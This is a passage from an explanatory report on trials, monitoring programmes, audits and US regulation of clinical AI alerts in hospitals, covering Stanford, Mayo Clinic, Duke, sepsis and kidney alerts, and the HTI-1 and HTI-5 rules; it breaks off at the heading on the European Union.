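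Clinicians may also have made too little use of good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered most of their decisions about how far to follow it unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool.

A configuration error temporarily gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, and the team recorded 45 protocol violations as a result. As in Mayo Clinic's paging trial, a log of assignments alone would not have shown the problem.

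### Comparing fast and slow responses to sepsis alerts

Evidence that AI sepsis alerts save lives comes mainly from studies without random assignment. One of the best known, by Roy Adams and colleagues (2022), evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

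All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares faster and slower confirmation of alerts and cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because how quickly clinicians respond is not random. They may respond sooner when a patient looks very ill, when an infection is obvious or when the shift has enough staff.

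Staffing alone could produce such a result. Suppose fast confirmation has no effect on survival. On well-staffed shifts, 14% of 1,000 patients die and staff confirm 80% of alerts quickly. On short-staffed shifts, 20% of another 1,000 patients die and staff confirm 40% quickly. Mortality is then 16% after fast confirmation and 18.5% after slow confirmation. The comparison could also hide a real benefit if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

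Better logs would not remove this problem, because a log omits many of clinicians' reasons for responding quickly or slowly. TREWS already recorded responses well. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Several of the researchers had financial ties to the company Bayesian Health, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

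UC San Diego's evaluation of COMPOSER compared patients before and after the launch and found a 17% relative reduction in mortality. It accounted for seasons, existing trends and changes in the mix of patients, but other improvements in care at the time could have contributed to the reduction. A randomized trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, offers firmer evidence that a machine-learning alert can speed up treatment. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the control group.

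### The crossover trial in Bern

The trial behind the Bern logs randomizes two intensive care units instead of individual patients. According to the registry entry on Veeva, the units take turns using BEACON and giving standard care. Staff in a unit therefore do not have to switch between patients with and without alarms, and each unit serves as its own comparison. However, staff may remember what they learned from the alarms after BEACON is switched off. With only two units, a change in one, such as a new senior doctor, could also distort the result.

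The main outcome is a win ratio. To calculate it, researchers pair each patient in one group with each patient in the other and compare them on the most serious outcome, usually death. If the two patients tie, they are compared on the next most serious outcome. If BEACON patients do better in 5,500 pairs and worse in 5,000, the win ratio is 1.1. The Bern analysis adjusts for how ill patients were on admission.

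BiotechHunter's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON* gives a planned size of 1,962 patients and an expected completion date of May 2027 for the main data, so there are no outcome results yet. Both registry pages list the trial as not yet recruiting, although the logging pilot has already used data from the trial's intervention arm. If the hospital also records silent alarms during standard care, the trial could supply the comparison group that the pilot lacked.

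### Routine testing at NYU Langone

Randomized tests can also be part of a hospital's everyday work. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes ten projects that NYU Langone Health in New York completed in a year, using data the hospital already collected. The support team cost less than $350,000 annually.

One project compared two versions of an alert reminding nurses to give flu vaccinations. The EHR could randomize patients but not nurses, so almost every nurse saw both versions. The team found no difference in how often nurses accepted the two versions. They also found that the alert was firing in the operating room, and that staff were recording vaccine refusals in the wrong place, so it kept firing after patients had refused. It fired 91,168 times over 3,941 patient-days, or about 23 times per patient per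 day.

The team next tested alerts about smoking, this time randomizing whole practices. The most effective version told doctors that they could bill for counseling. The team estimated that using this version everywhere would lead doctors to prescribe quit-smoking medication to 1,842 more patients a year. *Using Rapid Randomized Trials to Improve Health Care Systems* reports that NYU Langone has since run more than 20 randomized projects.

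### Is it ethical to withhold alerts?

Hospitals often don't know whether an alert helps patients, which weakens the ethical objection to withholding it in a trial. Many US health systems and Britain's National Health Service had adopted kidney alerts before the Yale trial found possible harm. A hospital that switches on an untested alert for everyone also exposes patients to an unknown risk, and without a control group it may never notice any harm.

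The young adult's death at Penda shows how a control group may put patients at risk. The system had logged warnings that might have saved the patient, but the clinician could not see them. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing staff in both groups any alert above a second, very high threshold. But the trial could then not measure the alerts' effect on the sickest patients, who may benefit most. In the TREWS study, the difference in mortality was larger among patients flagged as high risk, at 4.5 percentage points.

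Consent is difficult too. The Yale trial's ethics boards waived it because they considered the risk minimal, and because telling control patients about their kidney injury would have defeated the purpose of the control group. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect". NYU Langone does not let patients or clinicians opt out, but it limits its program to improving how accepted care is delivered, and uses clinical trials to study whether a treatment is safe or effective. A new sepsis model probably belongs in a clinical trial, because nobody knows beforehand whether its alerts will help. At Penda, Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from patients and clinicians, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. Getting written consent would be much harder in an intensive care unit, where many patients are unconscious.

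Any such trial needs people outside the research team who can stop it. The Yale trial had an independent safety board, but its analyses did not separate results by hospital. Since the overall death rate ended up the same in both groups, the totals would have hidden the excess deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals. A board should see results for each site, even though checking more groups will produce more false alarms.

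The main practical obstacle is often the number of patients needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group, and more if it randomizes clinicians or wards. Detecting a rise in prompt antibiotic treatment from 60% to 68% takes about 560 per group. A single hospital can therefore test whether an alert changes treatment, but it will usually have to join with others to test whether the alert reduces mortality.

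Withholding an alert is easiest to justify when staff cannot respond to every alert. NYU Langone's community health workers, for example, were reaching only 7% of eligible emergency patients, so choosing patients at random did not reduce the number who got help. Withholding is hardest to justify when the alert prevents an obvious and serious mistake, such as a tenfold overdose. In that case, a hospital can instead randomize the alert's wording or which staff member receives it, so that no patient goes without a warning.

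## How hospitals run and audit monitoring programmes

After a trial ends, a trigger may stay in use for years while drugs, laboratory tests and software change. The hospital then needs people who check the trigger regularly and have the authority to change it or switch it off. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-part framework that Stanford Health Care uses for this work. System integrity covers whether the software runs and receives its data, performance covers whether its output is still accurate, and impact covers whether it still benefits patients and staff. For each measure, staff write down when they will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do.

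A trigger can fail on integrity, performance or impact while the other two look normal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework, gives the example of a Stanford model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. A review found that too few flagged patients were getting the next steps in their care. Staff changed the workflow rather than the model, and more patients then had the recommended tests. According to the same summary, engineers are responsible for the integrity measures, data scientists and clinical informatics staff for performance, and analysts and the department that uses the tool for impact.

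### A plan for a predictive model

The plan below applies Stanford's format to a sepsis alert like COMPOSER. The measures, limits and deadlines are illustrative.

| Part | Measure | Review | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of expected hourly runs that finished | Daily, by software | Data engineer | Below 99%: find the missing patients the same day; warn the wards if the model is down for over an hour |
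| Integrity | Missing or unusually old values for each input | Weekly | Data engineer | Trace the cause and replay the affected scores |
| Performance | Positive predictive value and sensitivity, overall and for chosen patient groups | Monthly | Data scientist | After a CUSUM alarm: review 50 charts within two weeks, then propose a fix |
| Impact | Time from score to display, and from display to treatment | Monthly | Sepsis nurse lead | Interview staff on the slowest wards and change how the alert reaches them |
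| Impact | Alerts per nurse per shift | Monthly | Sepsis nurse lead | Above the agreed limit: review the threshold and suppression rules |
| All | Whether to keep, change or retire the model | Yearly | AI governance committee | Record the decision and the reasons |

Warning the wards when an alert is down matters because nurses who are used to the alert may take its absence as a good sign. Ghosh and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will happen when an algorithm cannot run. For a sepsis alert, nurses could go back to a paper checklist until the model is working again.

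### A plan for a generative tool

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, Stanford's system for using large language models on patients' records. It includes seven "automations", which apply a fixed prompt to many charts. One flags hospital patients who may be suitable for hospice care. The measures and results in the table are Stanford's. The last column adds a suggested review date, owner and action for each measure.

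| Part | Measure | Result | Possible review, owner and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Runs, errors, response time and amount of text processed | Few errors in over 7,500 jobs across the automations | Daily; engineer; rerun failed charts |
| Performance | Share of rated flags with which clinicians agreed | 81% | Monthly; hospice doctor; below 70%, read the rejected cases and revise the prompt |
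| Performance | Accuracy on a benchmark of charts that clinicians have labeled | No figure published | At every change of language model; data scientist; keep the old model if accuracy falls |
| Impact | Share of confirmed patients whom staff referred to inpatient hospice care | 20% | Quarterly; head of the hospice service; ask why the other patients had no referral |

The 81% covers only patients the tool flagged, so it doesn't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. Clinicians had also seen the flag before judging the patient, which may have made them more likely to agree. The 20% is hard to interpret without more detail, because a flag can also mean that a patient may become suitable later, and some patients may decline.

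The right target depends on what the automation is for. Another automation looks for infections after surgery, and its target is for trained reviewers to confirm only 10% of its flags. The target is low because Stanford designed the automation to miss as few infections as possible, and the reviewers filter out the false alarms.

The benchmark can also expose faults in the data feed. Stanford periodically extracts some of the benchmark patients' records again and compares them with the originals. A difference can reveal a retrieval fault or a change in how staff document care, even if the language model has not changed. Stanford also adds cases that clinicians have judged during their work. Those cases come from patients the tool flagged, so without other additions, the share of benchmark patients the tool missed would gradually shrink.

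ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient, so there is no fixed set of correct answers. The team sorted the logged questions by task and found that about 30% were requests for summaries. It then took a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, split each of the 719 summaries in it into claims and compared them with the chart. The average summary contained 1.60 claims that contradicted the chart and 0.73 that had no support in it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim.

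User ratings would not have given this information, because only about 5% of users left any and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. A clinician who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long chart is also unlikely to notice a wrong date in the summary. However, the error count weights a wrong date for an old operation the same as a wrong potassium result, so a hospital should have clinicians grade a sample of the errors by potential harm.

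### Daily, weekly and yearly checks at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic's radiology department has 17 algorithms it built itself. Most outline organs or process images and do not trigger care, but they depend on data feeds and routing rules similar to those behind AI triggers. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) explains how the department's FAST team (Framework for AI Software Technology) has monitored them since spring 2024.

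Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and users file tickets about errors they notice. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the kinds of images or patients have changed. An alert also appears when the data include a new scanner model or a value outside the previous range. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in depth and asks its users for feedback.

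The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped. One maps nerve fibers in the brain and normally ran about 29 times a week. Its count fell to zero because someone had changed the scans' description, so the routing software no longer recognized them. IT staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team updated the routing rules. The other algorithm outlined the prostate for radiation treatment and stopped after a change in the hospital's technical systems. The team retired it because the hospital already had a similar model.

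These failures would have barely shown in a chart of total runs. The department's algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and one that measures body composition accounts for 8,158 of them. Each algorithm therefore needs its own chart. For rarely used algorithms, a week without runs can be normal. If an algorithm averages three runs a week and they occur independently, about 5% of weeks will have none. Two weeks in a row without runs would be a better reason to investigate.

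It took longer to explain why an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck crashed more and more often during 2024. The running average of its crash rate stayed below 5%, which looked acceptable. Specialists needed a median of 19 minutes to finish a case when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when they had to start from scratch. They filed tickets about the crashes, but each case looked different. At the annual review, the team compared all the failures and found that most involved large images or very thin slices from a new type of CT scanner.

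The team changed the rules so that these scans no longer go to the algorithm, and began developing a model that can handle them. This was sensible, because the algorithm had run for over an hour on some of them before crashing. But the change also lowers the failure rate by leaving patients out, so a hospital that does this should track the share of eligible patients who get a result.

How often people use an algorithm is harder to measure than how often it runs. Some results appear in a viewer where radiologists can accept them, reject them or send them for correction. Counting those clicks misses radiologists who read a result without clicking. It can also overstate use. When clicks on the body composition results suddenly rose, the team traced the increase to one new user who had been clicking on them by mistake while looking for kidney stone measurements. Accepted results can enter the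 patient's record, so the team improved its training materials.

Cook and colleagues report that radiologists used to be the ones who noticed missing results, and that the team now often finds such problems first. They do not measure how much earlier the team finds them.

### Who notices a problem and who can fix it

The person who sees a change on a chart often cannot explain or correct it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed its monitoring software, VAMOS, with this in mind. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes nine design sessions with clinicians, hospital leaders and technical staff, followed by interviews with eight people about a working version. Specialists from several fields also reviewed the software for usability problems.

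Based on users' needs, VAMOS has a dashboard of performance across models, summaries that expand on request and a separate page for each model. A hospital leader can see that a model needs attention without reading statistics, and a data scientist can open the details. Salwei and colleagues found that the harder problem was helping people in different departments work together when a model's performance declines. The study concerns the design of VAMOS, so it is still unclear whether the tool helps staff fix problems faster.

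At Duke Health, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). The hospital's ordinary safety report now includes an AI flag. When someone uses it, the two owners, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the severity, root cause and planned fix, and the owners carry out the fix. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

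Complaints that are not safety events, such as an alert that appears at an awkward time, go into a separate database. Dashboards show trends in both safety events and complaints by severity, tool and location. This design avoids a second reporting system but, like MedStar's, depends on staff suspecting that AI was involved. The paper gives no figures on how many events the flag has caught. One of its three authors leads AI evaluation at Duke.

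Joyce and colleagues also recommend that the team overseeing a tool should, where possible, exclude anyone from the team that introduced it. People who have spent a year launching an alert may be reluctant to switch it off. Hospitals should name a new owner whenever a tool's owner leaves, and keep a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, including those added in a vendor's update.

### Flagging doubtful results in real time

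The programs at Stanford and Mayo mostly find problems after the tool has processed many patients. A group in Stanford's radiology department has developed the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which can warn about a single result while the radiologist is still looking at it. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model checks an AI tool for detecting bleeding in the brain.

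A hospital can monitor an AI tool that reads scans by having five other models, each with a different design, analyze the same scan. Software then counts how many agree with the tool. If all five agree, the radiologist has more reason to trust the result, and if few do, the radiologist can look again or ask a colleague. The method needs only the scan and the tool's answer, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose workings are secret.

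The group tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main tool reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy whether bleeds were common or rare, but when it reported no bleed, they helped only where bleeds were fairly common. Suppose, for example, that the main tool misses 10% of bleeds and never reports one that isn't there, and that the monitor flags half of the misses but also 5% of the normal scans. Where bleeds are rare, most of the flagged scans would be normal.

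| Share of 1,000 scans with a bleed | Missed bleeds | Misses flagged | Normal scans flagged | Share of flags that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 49 | 2% |

Both hospitals get 50 flags, but in the second a radiologist would recheck 49 normal scans to find one bleed. A hospital should therefore use its own rate of bleeds to set the limit for flags.

As with the repeated answers in San Diego, agreement does not prove accuracy. The monitor's errors tended to involve very faint bleeds and features that looked like blood, which radiologists also find difficult. The monitor also worked less well for some groups by sex, age and race, and each new use requires labeled scans for training. Fang and colleagues expect that the approach could work for other tasks, but they tested it only on brain bleeds.

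### How the programs compare

| Program | What it checks | Source of data | How staff recognize a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's automations | Errors, agreement and follow-up | Software logs, benchmark charts, clinicians' answers | Results below a target or worse than before |
| Mayo's radiology algorithms | Runs, failures, changes in images and patients | Routing logs, image data, tickets, corrected outlines | Control charts and tests comparing distributions |
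| Duke's safety reports | Events and complaints | Staff reports | Trends by severity, tool and location |
| Ensemble Monitoring Model | Confidence in each result | The scan and six models' answers | Too little agreement |

Clinicians' agreement has an advantage over the patient's later outcome, because a clinician can judge a flag before treatment has changed anything.

### How common monitoring is, and what it costs

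*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasize monitoring and maintenance. Practice seems to lag behind this advice. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions used improvised methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital then started checking once a year. Another interviewee's institution waited a while after a tool's launch, then compared its performance with the originally published figures.

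Both interviewees worked at large academic centers, so smaller hospitals may do less. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and concluded that continuous surveillance is underused and that hospitals' capacity to govern AI is unequal. Bryan Health, one of the systems that Joyce and colleagues describe, has five groups that can each assess a proposed tool with a 12-question form. It is still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch.

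Staff time is probably the largest cost. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month to run the language models behind its chat window, or $0.16 per question, but this excludes the engineers and clinicians who build and check the system. A hospital that reviews 100 charts a month for each of ten models, at 15 minutes a chart, needs 250 staff hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The leaders convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) think most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor AI comprehensively. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that poorer systems could struggle to afford their framework.

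Small hospitals also have too few alerts to detect a drop in accuracy quickly, but sharing data can help. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that collects results from certain AI tools at many sites and reports back to each one. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes another monitoring service, which its developers have so far tested only in simulation. Pooled data are much more likely to reveal a fault in a vendor's new version than a drug code that one hospital forgot to update, so even a small site needs its own run counts and test patients.

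Joyce and colleagues suggest matching the monitoring effort to the risk. For a low-risk tool, a feedback button and an occasional review may be enough. A sepsis alert needs closer monitoring, and a hospital that cannot provide it should consider whether to use the alert. Fang and colleagues would shift some of the work to vendors by requiring them to make monitoring possible before they can sell a tool.

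### Auditing the monitoring program

A dashboard without warnings can mean that every model is working or that the monitoring has failed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robotics, lists ways monitors fail, including gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes judging the monitoring of AI agents by the serious events it misses, its false alarms, and the time it takes to detect and contain a problem. A hospital can audit its own monitoring with the same measures, preferably using an auditor who does not run the programme.

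Five checks would supply most of the evidence. Hospitals or researchers have documented parts of each check, and the rest comes from proposals or other fields.

| Check | Documented | Proposed or inferred from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Compare event counts | Mayo's weekly run counts | Matching every alert across the model server, alert table and EHR audit log |
| Use test patients | The Boston thyroid alert failed on test patients; Stanford re-extracts benchmark charts | Sending test patients through the whole chain on a schedule |
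| Insert known faults | The developers of EHR2Trace planted 28 faults to test their software | Planting faults in a copy of a hospital's system and timing the response |
| Sample cases without a trigger | Stanford samples ordinary chat sessions | Expert review of random patients who had no alert |
| Follow up past signals | Mayo investigates tickets; Duke records causes and fixes | An independent check that each signal led to a decision |

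**Comparing counts.** Suppose a hospital has 200 patients for a full day, and its sepsis model should run every hour for each patient.

| Step | Record | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Runs due | Admissions list | 4,800 |
| Runs finished | Model server | 4,752 |
| Scores above the threshold | Model server | 130 |
| Alerts held back by suppression rules | Model server | 70 |
| Alerts sent to the EHR | Model server | 60 |
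| Alerts received | Alert table | 57 |
| Alerts displayed | EHR audit log | 51 |

The 48 missing runs belong to two patients whose admission messages were lost. Three alerts were lost between the server and the EHR. Six more reached the EHR, but nobody opened the chart. The auditor should match individual alerts as well as totals, because the totals would still agree if three alerts were lost and three others arrived twice.

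A useful set of fictional test patients includes one just above the alert threshold, one just below it, one with a missing laboratory result and one in comfort care, whose alert the rules should suppress. Staff can run these patients through the system after every software change and at regular intervals. Staff should follow each alert to the pager or screen where a nurse would see it, including at night and at weekends. Test patients need clear labels so that nobody treats them as real or counts them in the statistics. But if the software handles labelled patients differently, the test may succeed while real alerts fail.

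When a hospital tests its monitoring with known faults, it should plant them in a copy of the system that receives real data in silent mode, because a fault planted in live care could harm someone. An engineer might change a drug code, delay laboratory results by six hours or block messages from one ward. The staff who read the dashboards should not know when to expect a fault. The auditor records when the fault began, when a signal appeared, when someone noticed it and when staff found the cause.

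The review schedule limits how quickly staff can find a fault. A fault that every review is certain to catch still goes unnoticed for an average of three and a half days with weekly reviews and six months with yearly ones. Even if staff catch all ten planted faults, their true detection rate for similar faults could plausibly be as low as 74%. Real faults may be harder to catch, because the engineer can plant only those that someone has thought of.

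**Cases without a trigger.** *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules do not yet allow. Hospitals could then no longer compare the AI's report with a radiologist's, so the paper proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

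The same idea works for alerts, but missed cases are rare. In the earlier example, 800 patients had no alert and 10 of them developed sepsis. A random sample of 100 charts would contain 1.25 of those 10 on average. Reviewing extra charts with scores just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 200 of the 800 patients scored just below it, and they include 7 of the 10 missed cases. Reviewing 80 of their charts and 20 of the others would find 2.9 missed cases on average.

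The auditor then has to weight the results to estimate the total number of missed cases. Each missed case near the threshold counts as 2.5 patients and each one among the low scores as 30, so a single unexpected case can greatly change the estimate. The low scores still need checking, because they can hide faults like the one with old lactate results in Bern. Reviewers should also get some charts of patients with alerts, without being told which they are, so that they don't expect every patient to be healthy.

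For every warning in the past year, the auditor can look up who received it, what that person decided and whether the measure returned to normal. Taking no action can be right if someone recorded a good reason. If staff dismissed most warnings without investigating, the limits may be too strict or the owner may lack time to follow them up.

The auditor can also estimate how many faults the monitoring programme missed by comparing its list with faults found in other ways, such as complaints from nurses. Suppose nurses reported 12 faults in a year, the programme found 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The programme caught half of the faults that nurses reported. If it caught the same share of all faults, there were about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 21, which leaves about 9 that nobody found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.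 In a hospital it probably underestimates the total, because a flood of false alerts is likely to appear on both lists, while an alert that silently stops for a few patients may appear on neither.

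## What law and accreditation require

The law requires few of these checks. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, most rules on clinical AI apply to the companies that supply it. Hospitals have fewer duties, and most of those date from before AI triggers were common. US agencies also share oversight, and Conteh and colleagues point out that no single body has authority over an AI tool for its whole life.

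### The US certification rule for health record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for EHR software. Developers don't have to take part, but hospitals rely on certified software to join Medicare's interoperability programs. More than 96% of hospitals use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

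ONC (2024) added requirements for AI in its HTI-1 rule. The decision-support part, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), has applied since January 1, 2025. It separates predictive tools, which learn from training data, from "evidence-based" tools, such as Boston's thyroid alert. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the evidence-based group covers advice actively presented to users, whether or not it interrupts them, but not software that starts an action without the user's knowledge.

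Certified software must let users give feedback on an alert and let selected staff export that feedback in a computer-readable format. Each exported entry must include the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. A hospital could use this data to study how staff respond to alerts. The requirement covers only evidence-based tools, so a certified EHR must be able to export a nurse's feedback on a fixed-rule alert but need not do so for a sepsis alert from a machine-learning model. The rule also doesn't require hospitals to use the export.

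For predictive tools, HTI-1 instead required developers to manage risks and to show users 31 "source attributes". These include the training data, the intended patients, the tool's performance and the plans for monitoring it. The attributes describe the model in general, so they don't record what happened to a particular patient, but a hospital can compare its own results with them.

Other certification criteria cover the EHR audit log. The software must record who viewed or changed patient data and when, and must not be able to alter or delete those entries. The security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) also requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. Neither these criteria nor the security rule requires a record of a model's version, inputs or score.

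### How HTI-5 cut the rule back

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025) proposed to drop the source attributes and the risk management duty. It argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use such details, and that it had no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening them. When it adopted HTI-1, the office had estimated that better information would help hospitals choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had found no sign of this. Developers had also complained that competitors outside the certification program did not have to meet the same requirements.

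This is weak evidence that the information was useless, because the requirement was less than a year old and hospitals have little reason to publish what their AI committees read. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the staff who buy and oversee AI tools, not clinicians at the bedside.

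ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the source attributes and the risk management requirements. The feedback export probably survives, because the proposal only renumbered that paragraph and Pennic does not list it among the removals.

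The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, including the one for audit reports, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. The final rule cuts 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic notes that ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements. Without the audit criteria, existing logs would have stayed in place, but certification would no longer have guaranteed that a new EHR product could keep an audit log.

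Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor tested a model or will monitor it will need to require that information in the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes at purchase and again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record which AI outputs their staff override or reverse. Its example, from outside clinical care, is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not, which nobody could have calculated from the final decisions alone.

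### FDA rules for triggers that are medical devices

The FDA's requirements apply only if a trigger is a medical device. Under US law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation independently.

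In January 2026, the FDA revised its nonbinding guidance on this exemption to be more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Alerts for time-critical decisions still generally count as devices, because a clinician may not have time to check the reasoning. Many sepsis alerts seem to fit that description. Even so, according to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools inside EHRs fall outside FDA review.

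If a trigger is a device, the reporting rules in 21 CFR Part 803 apply.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to the public |
| Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
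| Hospital | Serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. If a sepsis alert stops for a week and staff know of no resulting death or serious injury, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone outside, and the manufacturer may never learn of a fault it would have had to report. The reporting deadlines also start only when someone becomes aware of the event, and the silent failures in Boston went unnoticed for years.

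A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA that describes future changes to an AI model, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends explaining how users will learn of each update. An investigator can use the plan and the manufacturer's test records to see what changed between two versions, but not when a particular hospital switched.

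In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Its questions covered data sources, signs that should prompt further review, and how clinicians' use of a device affects results. Comments closed that December. A request for comment creates no duties, so the US still has no general requirement for manufacturers to publish how accurate their models remain after launch.

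### What US hospitals must do themselves

Some broader rules apply to AI without mentioning it. To take part in Medicare, hospitals must track medical errors and adverse events, analyze their causes and act to prevent them. This duty covers AI errors that harm patients, but the rule doesn't specify what evidence the analysis needs. Medicare also requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years. An HHS nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking accuracy by patient group could help a hospital meet this duty, but the rule doesn't require it.

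The most specific advice for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Their joint guidance of September 2025 covers seven areas:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
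- staff training

The guidance advises hospitals to monitor tools more closely the more directly they affect care, and to agree with vendors on who does what. It also encourages hospitals to share reports of AI-related events, without identifying details, through independent bodies such as patient safety organizations. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation by ignoring it. The two organizations said a voluntary certification program would follow.

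The Joint Commission's existing policy on sentinel events, those that cause death or serious harm, has more force. The Commission expects an accredited hospital to complete a thorough analysis and a plan of action within 45 business days. A hospital investigating an AI error could miss that deadline if the vendor holds the inputs and takes two months to hand them over.

### Confidential reports to patient safety organizations

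Hospitals may hesitate to write down what went wrong if a patient's lawyer could later obtain the document. To address this, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals report events to patient safety organizations, which collect and analyze reports from many providers. The reports and analyses a hospital prepares for this purpose are confidential, and courts cannot order their disclosure, with narrow exceptions.

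The legal protection for patient safety reporting does not cover original records. If a log shows that a sepsis alert fired at 14:00 and a nurse first saw it at 14:23, a court can order the hospital to produce the log, even if the hospital sent a copy to a patient safety organization. A team's discussion of why nobody opened the chart can be protected if the hospital holds it within its patient safety reporting system. A hospital also cannot use that system to avoid filing a report that the FDA requires.

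Confidentiality encourages frank accounts but can delay sharing lessons with other hospitals and the vendor. The law lets a hospital share protected material about an FDA-regulated product with the company that must report on it. If the trigger is not a device, that exception does not apply, and the hospital needs another, such as the one for material stripped of details that identify the people and organizations involved. Either way, the hospital can send the vendor the original logs, subject to privacy law.

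### The European Union

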